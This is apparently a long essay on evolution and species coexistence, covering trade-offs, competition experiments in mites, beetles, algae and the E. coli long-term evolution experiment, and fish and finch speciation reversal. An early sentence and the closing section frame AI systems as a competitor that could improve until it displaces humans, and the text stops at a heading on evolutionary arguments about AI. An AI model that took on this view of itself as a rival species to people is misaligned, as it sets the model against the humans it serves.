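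Biologists have not found a Hutchinsonian demon, a species that outperforms its competitors in every respect. If one had evolved and spread everywhere, it would have excluded all its competitors, yet many competing species exist. Organisms have limited energy and material, so a plant that makes more toxin has less left for seeds. One body also has to serve many purposes. For example, a finch's bill cannot be the best size for both small seeds and woody fruits.

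Other drawbacks come from the species around an organism. Loeuille and Rohr note that some plant defences repel animals that eat many kinds of plant but attract specialists that eat only that plant. Traits that attract pollinators can also attract herbivores. A species that becomes very common also provides more food for its enemies, which may have happened to garlic mustard if soil organisms caused its decline.

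Particular trade-offs can be missing, as they were in the laboratory algae and in Hausch and colleagues' seed beetles. Loeuille and Rohr add that a trade-off may be absent only temporarily, because a plant's specialist enemies have not yet reached its new range or because energy is plentiful. Until the enemies arrive or energy runs short, selection pushes the trait in one direction and the species behaves like a demon towards its neighbours, which may not survive that long.

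The absence of Darwinian demons, hypothetical organisms that maximize every component of fitness at once, is evidence about how organisms are built. The coexistence condition does not limit how large the fitness ratio κ1/κ2 can become, so for a competitor that is not an organism, such as an AI system, any limit would have to come from that competitor's own trade-offs.

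## Experiments that measured coexistence before and after evolution

In the models, whether evolution helps competitors coexist depends on details such as the resources they use and the trade-offs they face. Researchers have tested this by letting competitors evolve in ponds, flasks and boxes of leaves and then measuring how strongly they compete. Some of these experiments can show whether evolution changed the competitors' niches or the gap in their competitive abilities.

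### How the experiments work

In most of these experiments, researchers divide each species into several populations and let some evolve with the competitor and others without it. They then raise all the populations in the same conditions for a generation or two, so that effects of the mothers' surroundings fade. Finally, they put individuals together in different numbers and count the offspring.

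Fragata, Godinho and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution in Response to an Abiotic Stress Shapes Species Coexistence*, placed a female spider mite on a leaf disc, either alone or with one, three or nine other females. The others belonged to her own species or to a rival one. Two weeks later the researchers counted the adult females on the disc. They used the counts to fit the Ricker model, which for species 1 reads:

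N1(t+1)/N1(t) = λ1·exp(−α11·N1(t) − α12·N2(t))

Here λ1 is the number of daughters that a female leaves when she has no competitors. The coefficients α11 and α12 measure how fast that number falls as her own species and the other species become more common. Niche overlap, ρ, has the same formula as in the Lotka-Volterra model, but the competitive ability ratio now includes growth:

κ1/κ2 = (ln λ1/ln λ2)·√(α21·α22 / (α12·α11))

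Suppose that a female leaves 20 daughters alone, 8.1 with nine others of her own species and 12.8 with nine of the other species. Then α11 is 0.10 and α12 is 0.05. If the other species responds in the same way, the two are evenly matched and their overlap is 0.5. Evolution in species 1 could change this in several ways:

| What evolves in species 1 | Niche overlap, ρ | κ1/κ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 1.00 |
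| Females without competitors leave 40 daughters, not 20 | 0.50 | 1.23 |
| The other species harms it half as much | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| It limits itself 50% more | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Faster growth changes only the ratio, while a change in any competition coefficient changes both quantities.

For microbes, researchers often use a quicker method, which Zhao and colleagues applied to the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They mix two types at two starting proportions and measure how much faster type 1 grows than type 2. Suppose type 1 grows faster by 0.4 when it starts at 10% of the mixture, and slower by 0.4 when it starts at 90%. Its advantage falls by 0.8 as its share rises by 0.8, so the slope is −1. A steeper fall means less niche overlap, and a slope of zero means that neither type benefits from being rare.

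The same test shows whether the pair can coexist, which requires each type to grow faster than the other when it is rare. If type 1's advantage were 0.9 at the low starting share and 0.1 at the high one, the slope would still be −1, but type 2 would grow more slowly than type 1 even when rare, and would die out. The two pairs have the same niche difference and differ only in the gap in competitive ability between their types. Researchers estimate that gap separately, from the density each type reaches when it grows alone.

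Researchers can tell whether coexistence changed by comparing evolved populations with their ancestors, which microbiologists can keep frozen and revive. Coexistence can become much easier or harder without any contribution from the competitor, so researchers identify the competitor's effect by comparing populations that evolved with and without it.

### Competitors that evolved together

Duckweeds reproduce mainly by budding, so a population evolves as some clones replace others. Hart, Turcotte and Levine (2019), in *Effects of rapid evolution on species coexistence*, grew two duckweed species together in outdoor ponds for 10 to 15 generations. They let the plants evolve in some ponds and prevented evolution in others by regularly replacing the plants with others of the same species from single-species stocks, a method described in Turcotte, Hart and Levine (2017), *An experimental test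 of the effects of rapid evolution on species coexistence*. In the ponds where plants were replaced, the competitor still crowded them, but its selective effect could not build up over the generations.

Competition changed the mix of clones within those few generations. Where the plants could evolve, the abundances of the two species moved closer together, although evolution did not change whether they could coexist. The competitive hierarchy changed, which *Rapid evolution influences species coexistence in aquatic plant communities* (Hart, Turcotte and Levine, 2023) describes as a reversal, but the niches did not become more different. A fall in the ratio towards 1 is enough to bring the abundances closer together, as in the Lotka-Volterra pair with an overlap of 0.5.

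A reversal does not necessarily favor coexistence in the long run. As the ratio falls from above 1 to below it, it passes through values at which the species are evenly matched, so their abundances converge for a while. If evolution continued in the same direction, the ratio could fall below the range that allows coexistence. Fifteen generations are too few to tell whether this would happen.

Experiments with bacteria can run for many more generations. Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2016) let pairs of *E. coli* lineages evolve together for 1,100 generations. According to Hausch and colleagues, this did not reduce niche overlap or make coexistence more stable, and they count the experiment among those in which competition favoured greater competitive ability. Fragata and colleagues report that the lineages continued to coexist, as the duckweeds did, but by a different mechanism from before.

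The native grass *Vulpia microstachys* provides a test outside the laboratory, because introduced brome grasses (*Bromus*) have invaded only part of its range. Germain, Srivastava and Angert (2019), in *The evolutionary ecology of species coexistence*, grew *Vulpia* from invaded (sympatric) and uninvaded (allopatric) areas in competition with *Bromus*. They reported in 2020 that the native was the weaker competitor but had evolved greater resistance to the invader. Fragata and colleagues cite this work, along with research by Sakarchi and Germain, as evidence that living with a rival causes species to evolve in their ability to compete with it. Because exposure to *Bromus* was not random, the two groups may also differ for other reasons, such as soil. Randomised experiments avoid this problem but rarely cover as many generations.

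A shared history with a rival species made no lasting difference to the seed beetles that Hausch and colleagues studied. They started 20 populations of each of two species, mixing five strains in each population so that selection had variation to act on. Ten populations of each species lived alone, and the other ten lived with the rival, starting at about 15% or 85% of their usual number. The beetles could lay eggs on adzuki beans or lentils. After four, eight and 12 generations, the researchers moved a few beans infested with one species into a population of the other and tracked the invaders for several more generations.

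After four generations, each species invaded better if it had evolved as the common species alongside its rival than if it had evolved alone. This advantage was gone by generation 12 because the other populations had caught up. Hausch and colleagues think that large populations under strong competition adapted faster. Competition changed the speed of evolution but not its direction. The generalist species, *Callosobruchus chinensis*, became a better invader whether or not it had met its rival, because it was adapting to lentils. Similarly, fruit flies that faced a new competitor and a new food at the same time adapted mainly to the food.

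Marine algae coexisted less well after evolving together. Briddon, Menéndez García and Ghedini (2025), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics between multiple competitors reduce phytoplankton coexistence*, kept the algae in dialysis bags, which let nutrients through but not cells, with four bags in each beaker. In ten beakers, each bag held a different species. In another three beakers per species, all four bags held the same species. After 19 weeks, the researchers mixed three of the species in flasks and followed them for 20 days. Ten flasks held algae that had evolved together, and ten held algae that had evolved apart.

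The alga *Amphidinium* dominated all the flasks, but its two rivals declined faster when the species had evolved together. Evenness, a measure of how equally species share the total, therefore fell sooner. One rival, *Tisochrysis*, also reached a lower peak volume. Total algal volume was the same whether or not the species had evolved together, so measuring only that would have shown no effect of evolution.

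All three species had become less sensitive to crowding by their own species, and Briddon and colleagues think *Amphidinium* dominated because it had changed the most. A wider gap in competitive ability would explain the result, but so would greater niche overlap, which lowers the weaker species' share. The study did not estimate the two separately. The bags also prevented the cells from touching, so the algae could not evolve responses to direct contact.

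### Competitors that evolved apart

Living without a competitor can also change how a species competes, as it did in the bacterium *Lactobacillus plantarum* (now *Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*). *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* describes an experiment that maintained 96 cultures of the bacterium with baker's yeast, and 48 cultures of each species alone, for about 925 generations. At the start the two species coexisted reliably, and the bacterium made up about half of the cells within ten days whatever their starting proportions. The bacterium also grew better with the yeast than alone. Both species survived to the end in 95 of the 96 mixed cultures.

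The researchers then paired each of three bacterial strains that had evolved alone with seven yeast strains, using four replicate cultures per pair. After 50 generations, one bacterial strain survived in only eight of its 28 cultures and another in only four. The third survived in all 28, though its average density fell. Bacteria that had evolved with yeast remained stable when paired with every yeast strain, including yeast that had evolved alone.

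Some of the mutations in the bacteria that had evolved alone probably disabled genes involved in carbon metabolism. All three strains competed less well against yeast when glucose was scarce. But they used glucose much as their ancestor did, so the researchers do not think that changes in glucose use ended coexistence. Without the yeast, the bacteria had lost both a competitor and a partner, and selection no longer favoured whatever had allowed them to live with the yeast.

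This case also shows the risk of judging competitive ability by how well a species grows on its own. The bacteria that evolved alone soon reached far higher densities in their own cultures than those that lived with yeast, but yeast displaced the bacteria that had evolved alone. The gap in density in separate cultures was the better predictor of coexistence in this experiment, but it does not show that the bacterium had become the stronger competitor.

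Spider mites gave a more surprising result. Fragata and colleagues kept two related species, *Tetranychus urticae* and *T. evansi*, apart for 40 generations. Half of the populations lived on ordinary tomato plants and half on plants that had taken up cadmium, a metal that harms the mites. No population met the other species until the tests. On cadmium plants, the fitted model predicted these outcomes:

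| | *T. urticae* evolved on ordinary plants | *T. urticae* evolved on cadmium plants |
|---|---|---|
| *T. evansi* evolved on ordinary plants | Both persist | *T. evansi* excludes *T. urticae* |
| *T. evansi* evolved on cadmium plants | *T. urticae* excludes *T. evansi* | Both persist |

If only one species had adapted to cadmium, it would lose to the other on cadmium plants. Adaptation did speed up the mites' growth on those plants, significantly in *T. urticae*. But adapted *T. evansi* limited its own growth more and was more sensitive to crowding by unadapted *T. urticae*. Adapted *T. urticae* barely harmed unadapted *T. evansi* but was strongly harmed by it. When both species had adapted, their growth rates were closer. *T. evansi*, the stronger competitor, also limited itself more and harmed *T. urticae* less, so the two could coexist across a wider range of growth rates.

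In Morita and Yamamichi's model, the first species to arrive adapts to the local environment and keeps the second from establishing. Among the mites, it seems that the first to arrive can instead adapt in a way that lets the second replace it. This may rarely happen on farms, because a tomato growing season lasts only about 15 mite generations, which Fragata and colleagues consider too short for adaptation to cadmium.

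Nobody has observed the predicted exclusions. To check the model, the researchers released six females of each species on plants and counted their descendants after two generations. The model captured the general pattern but consistently predicted too few *T. evansi*. The prediction that *T. evansi* would lose is therefore less secure than the prediction that it would win.

In another experiment, coexistence also came to depend on matched histories, but the partners had evolved together. *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion* describes pairs of *E. coli* and yeast grown together for 4,000 generations. They evolved to settle quickly at a stable mixture from a wide range of starting proportions, and replacing either partner with its ancestor disrupted the coexistence. Coexistence became more stable even though the yeast's share shrank, with *E. coli* rising from about 35–55%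 of the mixture at the start to 85–95% at the end.

The experiment in *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources* involved no competing species at all. The researchers grew five populations of the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* for about 285 generations in seven environments, including shortages of nitrogen, phosphorus and light. They then measured R\*, the lowest level of a resource at which a population can replace its losses. When one resource limits everyone, the population with the lowest R\* excludes the others. The formula is:

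R\* = m·k/(μ − m)

μ is the maximum growth rate, k is the resource level at which growth is half that rate, and m is the death rate, which was 0.56 per day. With μ at 1.5 per day, halving k halves R\*.

Phosphorus R\* fell by 43% to 85% in all five populations that evolved under a phosphorus shortage. Under a nitrogen shortage, nitrogen R\* fell in two populations, did not change in two and rose by 47% in one. Light requirements did not fall in any of the five populations grown in dim light, and rose in two.

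A gap can open between populations even when all of them improve. Suppose two populations began with the same phosphorus R\*, and one lowered it by 43% and the other by 85%. The first would then need 3.8 times as much phosphorus as the second to hold steady. If phosphorus were the only limiting resource, the second would exclude the first. The researchers predicted from the measured traits that adaptation had changed the outcomes of competition between their evolved populations, but they did not run the competitions.

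### Which quantity changes more often

The table below covers the experiments in which researchers controlled the conditions of evolution, so it leaves out the grasses.

| Organisms and history | Niche overlap | Competitive ability ratio | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duckweeds, 10–15 generations together | Did not fall | Hierarchy changed | Outcome unchanged |
| *E. coli* pairs, 1,100 generations together | Did not fall | Competitive ability rose | No more stable |
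| Seed beetles, up to 12 generations, together or apart | Not estimated; no lasting effect of shared history on the division of beans | Not estimated; the generalist invaded better with or without a shared history | Most pairs could invade each other, whatever their history |
| Marine algae, 19 weeks together or apart | Not estimated | Not estimated; the dominant species won by more after evolving together | Weaker after evolving together |
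| Spider mites, 40 generations apart | Range allowing coexistence widened when both adapted to cadmium | Gap narrowed when both adapted; turned against the adapted species when one did | Predicted exclusion if only one adapted |
| *L. plantarum*, about 925 generations without yeast | Weak predictor of coexistence | Better predictor, measured by density alone | Lost or weakened in all three strains |
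| *Chlamydomonas*, about 285 generations without other species | Not estimated | Phosphorus R\* fell 43–85% | Predicted outcomes changed |

Competitive ability changed in all of these experiments, but the change did not always alter coexistence. Niche overlap clearly changed only in the mites. Older work suggests the same pattern. Hausch and colleagues cite four studies in which coexistence grew stronger after competitors evolved together, and eight in which competitive ability either did not evolve or evolved in a way that did not promote coexistence.

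The formulas partly explain why. A mutation for faster growth changes only the ratio, as in the Ricker example. Overlap can also stay the same when competition changes. For example, if species 1 evolves to harm both species 20% more, the increases cancel in the formula for ρ.

The experimental conditions also make this result more likely. Many of the older experiments supplied a single food, so the species had no resources to divide between them. Algae compete for essential resources, which limits how far their niches can diverge. Briddon and colleagues add that they kept conditions constant, and that species may need a fluctuating environment to evolve different niches. The pattern is therefore better evidence about competitors in simple, steady environments than about competitors in general.

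Evolution can increase niche differences in at least two situations. When spider mites adapted to cadmium, the stronger species came to limit itself more, which widened the range for coexistence. Greater self-limitation lowers niche overlap even if neither species changes what it eats. Bacteria can also evolve to live on one another's waste, which creates a new niche by giving a competitor a resource that did not exist before.

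Measurement error also makes a change in overlap (ρ) hard to detect. If an experiment estimates each of the four competition coefficients with an independent error of 20%, the error in ρ is also about 20%, and a comparison of one pair before and after evolution could miss a fall from 0.5 to 0.3. With five replicate pairs, ρ would have to fall to about 0.39 to be detected. The same error affects the competitive ability ratio, so it cannot explain why only the ratio seems to change. But an experiment that detects no change in overlap could still have missed one large enough to matter. When ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the largest ratio that allows coexistence rises from 2 to 2.5.

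### What the experiments miss

Pairs in which evolution led to exclusion rarely appear in the evidence. Hausch and colleagues point out that researchers in the wild can only study competitors that are both still present. Laboratory studies also leave out exclusions. The beetle analysis omitted one culture because *C. maculatus* had excluded the other species by generation eight. The algal experiment began with four species, but the smallest, *Nannochloropsis*, disappeared from the mixed beakers after 16 weeks, and the experiment continued with the other three. Its measure of coexistence compares how evenly those three shared a flask and does not count the loss of the fourth. Omissions like these make evolution look less harmful to coexistence than it is.

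Another bias works in the opposite direction. Researchers usually choose species that can already coexist, because a pair that quickly loses a member gives them little to measure. Evolution can then preserve or destroy coexistence but cannot create it. In the worked example of Pastore and Barabás's model, species 2 could not have persisted with its initial traits but survived by evolving away from its rival. Experiments that exclude pairs that cannot initially coexist would miss this kind of rescue.

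Most runs are also short. The algae evolved for 19 weeks, but the researchers moved more than half of each bag's contents to fresh medium at most of the weekly transfers, and a third at the others, so a population needed to double only about 20 times in total to make up for the dilutions. If the beetle experiment had stopped after four generations, its results would have suggested that shared history makes species better invaders. Hausch and colleagues expect that over a much longer run the generalist would take over more of the specialist's niche and might exclude it, because they detected no disadvantage to the generalist from adapting to lentils. In *E. coli*, two lineages coexisted for more than 6,000 generations before one outcompeted the other, which is more than five times as long as any experiment in the table.

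In short experiments, selection acts mainly on the variation present at the start, and new mutations have little time to contribute. Hausch and colleagues chose this deliberately, because sexual species in the wild also adapt mostly from existing variation. New mutations matter more in bacteria, and over thousands of generations they could remove a trade-off that existed at the start.

The estimates also depend on the model that researchers fit. In several mite populations, other mites seemed to help slightly, so some competition coefficients came out negative. If α12 is negative and the other three coefficients are positive, the formula for ρ requires the square root of a negative number. Fragata and colleagues therefore used a method that tests whether the growth rates fall within the range that allows both species to persist, as Loeuille and Rohr's graphical approach does. Their "niche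 difference" is the width of that range, which does not translate directly into the ρ of other studies, so researchers cannot average the changes in the table above.

The Lotka-Volterra model can mislead when it does not suit the animals, as with the beetles. After 12 generations, the generalist reached 519 adults alone and 259 with its rival, while the specialist reached 465 alone and 210 with its rival. The two species therefore reached 50% and 45% of their solo numbers when together, which adds up to 95%. In the model, these shares add up to more than 100% for any two species that coexist stably, so the beetles would appear to have no niche differences and be unable to coexist. Yet most pairs could invade each other, probably because each bean supports only a few adults, however many eggs the beetles lay on it. Each species does best in one kind of bean, which protects it when it is rare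 without raising the total number of beetles much. Measuring invasion directly, as Hausch and colleagues did, avoids the error but does not separate niche overlap from competitive ability.

Individuals can also change without evolving. *Phenotypic plasticity promotes species coexistence* (2022) reports that two aquatic plants adjusted their traits when they competed, which allowed them to coexist where the researchers would otherwise have predicted exclusion. Common measures of niche difference did not capture this effect. A researcher who estimates coefficients from plants newly exposed to a competitor may therefore predict an exclusion that would not happen. Raising organisms in common conditions for a generation or two before a test removes these plastic responses, which isolates the effect of evolution but can make the predicted outcome less realistic.

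The outcome can also depend on the place. According to *Simulated Range Expansion Suggests Rapid Change in Biotic Resistance*, the duckweed *Lemna minor* currently excludes its relative *Spirodela polyrhiza* in the cold waters of northern Europe, although the two compete across most of their overlapping ranges. In the mites, the outcome for the evolved populations was clearly predictable on cadmium plants. On ordinary plants, the same populations' history made little difference, and small disturbances could have decided the outcome for most pairs.

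## Niche partitions that formed and later collapsed

Two competitors can divide their resources for thousands of generations, longer than most experiments run, and then lose that division. The record usually shows only that two types once existed and one remains. At least three causes can produce this record, and only one of them is improvement in one competitor.

In a competitive takeover, one type improves until its advantage is larger than the niche difference can offset, and the other dies out. In a merger, the conditions that kept two types from interbreeding disappear, and they blend into a single population. In a chance loss, an accident removes a type that could still have recovered from low numbers. The three causes predict different results if researchers repeat history or bring the missing type back:

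| Cause | Repeating history from just before the collapse | Returning the missing type | Genes of the missing type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive takeover | The same type usually dies out | It declines | Disappear |
| Merger | The types blend again if conditions change in the same way | It blends into the mixed population | Survive in the mixture |
| Chance loss | Both types usually persist | It increases | Disappear |

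Biologists can rarely run these tests on wild species, but frozen bacteria make both possible in the laboratory.

### Citrate users and glucose users

In 1988 Richard Lenski began a long-term evolution experiment with 12 populations of *E. coli*. Each day researchers move 1% of every culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria go through about 6.7 generations. They freeze a sample every 500 generations. The medium contains a little glucose, which limits growth, and 13 times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present.

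After about 31,000 generations, one population, Ara−3, produced bacteria that could grow weakly on citrate. By 33,000 generations their descendants used it well, and the population became several times larger. A minority that could not use citrate persisted beside them for more than 10,000 generations. The lineage of these glucose users had split from the citrate users' ancestors long before citrate use evolved.

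Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, worked out how the two ecotypes shared a flask. The protein that brings citrate into a cell exports another molecule in exchange, often succinate, fumarate or malate. Bacteria that can take up these three molecules can feed on them. Glucose users from generation 33,000 could not grow on them, but those from generation 34,000 could. Glucose users also started growing sooner after each transfer, which gave them first access to the glucose.

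Glucose users from generation 34,000 grew 1.14 times as fast over a day as those from generation 33,000 when the two competed in the presence of citrate users, but only 0.94 times as fast without citrate users. The glucose users had adapted to living beside citrate users and had become worse at living on glucose alone.

The citrate users also evolved to take up the molecules they released. The two ecotypes' diets therefore overlapped more, even as they continued to coexist. If this trend had continued, the citrate users could plausibly have taken over, and the glucose users did eventually disappear.

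### Rerunning the extinction

Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, dated the extinction of the glucose users' lineage to between generations 43,500 and 44,000. They tested 64 colonies from each sample for growth on citrate. About 6% of colonies could not use it up to generation 43,500, with no sign of a decline before the extinction. Every colony could use it from generation 44,000 onwards. A genetic test for a stretch of DNA that only the glucose users' lineage still carried gave the same dates, so the lineage had not simply evolved to use citrate.

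The natural hypothesis was that the citrate users had improved until they excluded the glucose users. They were more numerous and had a higher mutation rate, so they had more chances to improve. They might have released fewer of the molecules that the glucose users ate, or become better at taking up those molecules or glucose.

If mutants caused the extinction, they should already have been present in the last sample before it, because new mutations spread slowly. *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, 2015) calculates that a mutant with a 1% advantage needs about 330 generations to become ten times as common relative to its competitors. In 500 generations, it could become only about 33 times as common. A mutant that made up half the population at generation 44,000 would therefore have made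 up about 3% at generation 43,500.

Turner, Blount and Lenski revived the 43,500-generation sample and let 20 copies of the population evolve for 500 generations. For comparison, they did the same with 20 copies of the sample from generation 40,000. They expected the glucose users to die out in most or all of the copies from generation 43,500 and to survive in most or all of those from generation 40,000, but the glucose users survived in all 40. They also survived in a single population restarted from generation 43,000 and run for 2,500 generations, well past the original extinction.

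The glucose users survived in all 20 reruns from generation 43,500. If each rerun had carried a 50% chance of extinction, the odds of this would have been less than one in a million. The result doesn't rule out a smaller risk, because with a 10% chance of extinction in each rerun, the glucose users would still survive all 20 about 12% of the time.

The second test was stronger evidence against a takeover. The researchers added a glucose user from generation 43,000 to cultures of citrate users from before and after the extinction, at about 3,000 cells per millilitre, or roughly 0.001% of the population. In cultures that each contained a single strain of citrate user, the glucose users increased about a thousandfold within seven days, to about 4 million cells per millilitre. When they started at about 10% of the population, they fell to the same level. Their invasion growth rate was therefore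 positive, and the citrate users could also persist alongside them.

The glucose users also reinvaded whole populations from generations 44,000, 45,000 and 50,000, although they grew more slowly at first. They could not have done so if the citrate users had evolved to exclude them and kept that ability. Turner and colleagues identify two ways a takeover could still have happened. A citrate-using mutant might have excluded the glucose users and then died out, all within 500 generations. Or the glucose users might have evolved a weakness after generation 43,000, which a new citrate-using mutant then exploited. Both explanations require mutants to spread much faster than they normally do in this experiment.

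Ordinary chance cannot explain the loss either. The flask held more than 10 million glucose users before each transfer, and each cell had a 99% chance of being left behind. The probability that one transfer left all of them behind is less than 1 in 10^43,000. The glucose users should also have recovered from a moderate fall in numbers, because when rare they grew faster than the citrate users.

Turner and colleagues conclude that a rare accident caused the extinction, perhaps soap residue in a flask or a fault in the water used for the medium. The glucose users were the smaller group, so an accident that killed most of the bacteria would have been more likely to eliminate them. The researchers reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, and nobody recorded an accident. In Science News' *Extinction in lab bottle was a fluke, experiment finds*, the population biologist Alan Hastings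 says the researchers will never know what event caused it.

Some citrate users evolved to begin taking over the glucose users' niche, but only after the glucose users had gone extinct. In the whole population from generation 50,000, reintroduced glucose users reached only about 300,000 cells per millilitre, less than a tenth of their usual level. A researcher with samples from only generations 43,000 and 50,000 might have wrongly concluded that this adaptation by the citrate users caused the extinction.

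The low density at generation 50,000 also exaggerates how far the niche would have eroded if both ecotypes had survived. The reintroduced strain had stopped evolving at generation 43,000, whereas the citrate users had evolved for another 7,000 generations. Surviving glucose users would probably have improved as well. Turner and colleagues have kept the population they restarted from generation 43,000 so that they can compare the two histories.

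### A partition that a better competitor destroyed

The same experiment contains a probable takeover, in population Ara−1. Maddamsetti and colleagues tracked 42 mutations through 40 frozen samples from its first 20,000 generations. Two lineages began to spread from a common background around generation 5,000. One was the majority by generation 8,000 and remained so for thousands of generations. Its share fell steeply and then recovered between about generations 11,000 and 13,000, but it was extinct by generation 15,000.

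The two lineages coexisted for more than 6,000 generations. Without a niche difference, a lineage with a constant 1% advantage would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 1,300 generations. Competition experiments at three starting ratios showed that the lineages had evolved an interaction that favoured the rarer one and had prevented immediate exclusion.

The advantage from being rare was slight. The lineage that eventually won acquired many more beneficial mutations than its competitor while the two coexisted, and their combined effect outweighed that advantage. The pair began within the range that allows coexistence and left it because one lineage improved more than the other. The losing lineage had been more common for most of that time, so its abundance was a poor guide to the outcome.

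This explanation is based on the order of events in the frozen samples and on the competition experiments. Unlike Turner and colleagues, Maddamsetti and colleagues did not replay the extinction, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often the same lineage would have won.

### A pair that has not collapsed

Two ecotypes in a third population, Ara−2, have continued to improve without either eliminating the other. Researchers call them L and S, after the large and small colonies they form on a plate. They had separated by generation 6,500, and *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that both were still present after more than 70,000 generations.

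L grows faster on glucose and releases acetate. S is better at using the acetate and at surviving after the glucose runs out. If L becomes too common, the extra acetate helps S recover, and if S becomes too common, L gains because it has fewer fast-growing rivals for the glucose. Both lineages have kept acquiring beneficial mutations, and their shares of the population have swung widely, but Maddamsetti and colleagues note that neither has gained a large enough advantage to exclude the other.

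A single strain that grew quickly on both glucose and acetate could replace the pair, as a generalist replaces two specialists in Wickman and colleagues' model. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that no such strain took over in more than 14,000 generations. The likely reason is that mutations have not removed the trade-off between growing quickly on one and growing quickly on the other.

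The niche also seems to reappear when one ecotype is absent. In *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential*, researchers grew an S strain from generation 6,500 alone in 12 cultures. After about 60 generations, two of the cultures contained both large and small colonies. The surviving type began to fill the empty niche, as in the citrate population, but here it did so within days.

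Nine of the 12 populations, including Ara−2, produced two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations while both continued to adapt. Ara−1 therefore shows that improvement can destroy a partition, but not that it usually does. The contrast with Ara−2 suggests that the strength of the original niche difference matters. In Ara−1, a slight advantage when rare lasted about 6,000 generations, whereas in Ara−2, a division based on two foods and a trade-off between them has lasted at least ten times as long. With only two pairs to compare, other differences between the populations could also be responsible.

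### Species pairs that merged

The *E. coli* ecotypes in this experiment cannot merge because they do not exchange genes, but populations of fish and birds can if they have not been separate for long. Some small lakes in British Columbia contain two kinds of threespine stickleback, a small fish. The benthic kind feeds on large invertebrates at the bottom, and the limnetic kind lives in open water. *Inferring the evolution of reproductive isolation* reports that the two occasionally interbreed, but that the hybrids feed and grow poorly and leave few offspring.

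*Admixture between Ancient Lineages, Selection, and the Formation of Sympatric Stickleback Species-Pairs* reports that the two species interbreed at a rate of about 5%. This would be enough to merge them if hybrids survived and bred as well as other fish, so the pair lasts only because conditions in the lake keep hybrids at a disadvantage. If 5% of each species' young were hybrids, halfway between the two in every trait, and had no such disadvantage, the average difference between the species would shrink by 5% each generation. It would halve in about 14 generations, and only 8% would be left after 50.

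In Enos Lake, the two kinds of stickleback merged around the time that American signal crayfish became established. *Speciation Reversal in European Whitefish (Coregonus lavaretus (L.)) Caused by Competitor Invasion* summarises the explanation that the crayfish may have changed where the sticklebacks lived, how they mated or what they ate. The timing fits this explanation, but the evidence comes from one lake and the cause is unconfirmed. Neither kind is known to have become a better competitor than the other.

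The evidence is stronger for whitefish in Swiss and other Alpine lakes, because many of these lakes changed in a similar way. During the twentieth century, farm run-off and poorly treated sewage added large amounts of phosphorus to the water. More algae grew, and the bacteria that decomposed them used up the oxygen in the deep water. *Genomic signatures of relaxed disruptive selection associated with speciation reversal in whitefish* explains that the oxygen loss was most severe at the lake bed, where whitefish eggs develop.

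Whitefish species had stayed distinct partly by spawning at different depths. As the deep spawning grounds deteriorated, the range of usable depths shrank, so shallow and deep spawners interbred more. A change in food supply also altered the selection that had kept them different. The lakes lost about 38% of their whitefish species through a combination of interbreeding and population decline.

*Phenotypic and genetic divergence within a single whitefish form* (Hirsch, Eckmann and colleagues, 2013) gives a partial test of what keeps whitefish niches separate, using a lake whose nutrients had returned to pre-pollution levels. Whitefish that spawned in shallower water grew faster, had body shapes better suited to feeding on the bottom and had more specialised diets than those that spawned deeper. Genetic markers showed that fish spawning at different depths were reproductively isolated. The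 study could not determine whether these differences had survived the pollution or were evolving again. Either way, the result fits the idea that depth and food maintain the separation, and would not be expected after an irreversible competitive takeover, though restoring the lake does not bring back species that have already disappeared.

On Santa Cruz in the Galápagos, there is evidence that ground finches have lost some of their niche separation, but not that they have merged completely. The small, medium and large ground finches divide seeds by size, and the medium species has two forms with different beak sizes. *Urbanization erodes niche segregation in Darwin's finches* attributes a weakening of these divisions to urban growth. Human food is everywhere in the town of Puerto Ayora but absent from El Garrapatero, a remote site 12 kilometres away.

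Food that any beak can handle would remove much of the advantage of having a specialised one. On Daphne Major, by contrast, a shortage of seeds caused the beaks of two finch species to diverge. *Darwin's small and medium ground finches might have taste preferences* concludes that any preferences are not for human foods, so the birds may eat these foods mainly because they are easy to find.

Greater overlap in diet does not necessarily mean stronger competition, because two species can eat the same things without depriving each other if food is plentiful. The two forms of the medium ground finch are the most likely to merge, because they already belong to the same species. The small, medium and large ground finches could share much of their diet and still remain separate species.

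### When more than one cause is involved

Of these collapses, only the one in Ara−1 has strong evidence that a competitor improved and eroded the niche difference. The citrate population lost an ecotype that could still have lived there, and the sticklebacks and whitefish mainly lost the conditions that kept them separate. But competition can also start a merger, and environmental change can start a takeover.

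The whitefish of the Pasvik river system in northern Europe had two forms that lived and fed in different parts of the water. Then vendace, a related fish, invaded. The study of the Pasvik whitefish found that the vendace displaced one form into the other's habitat, where the two interbred and became genetically more alike. Neither whitefish form had outcompeted the other. By contrast, the brown anoles that reached the Florida islands drove the green anoles into a different part of the trees. The effect of an invader thus depends on whether the species it displaces can move into a habitat that a close relative isn't already using.

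*Beware batch culture* simulates digital organisms in which two ecotypes, A and B, evolved to coexist in a fluctuating environment, like that of a flask that receives fresh medium at intervals. When the researchers moved the longest-evolved populations to a constant environment, coexistence failed in half of the runs. In 80% of those failures, faster-growing mutants of A drove B extinct.

During the same period, the A organisms came to take up an average of 1.69 kinds of molecule instead of 1.17, and to produce 5.66 instead of 7.14. B therefore faced a competitor with a wider diet and probably had fewer by-products to live on. The mutants that removed B were better competitors, but they had the opportunity only once the fluctuations ended.

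## What a niche difference between humans and AI systems would be

In the *E. coli* population Ara−1, one lineage improved until a slight niche difference no longer protected the other. Some researchers expect AI systems to improve until the same happens to people. Others think it is a mistake to compare people and AI systems to rival species. Whether the comparison holds depends on what each term in the coexistence condition would refer to when one competitor is an AI system.

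### Evolutionary arguments about AI

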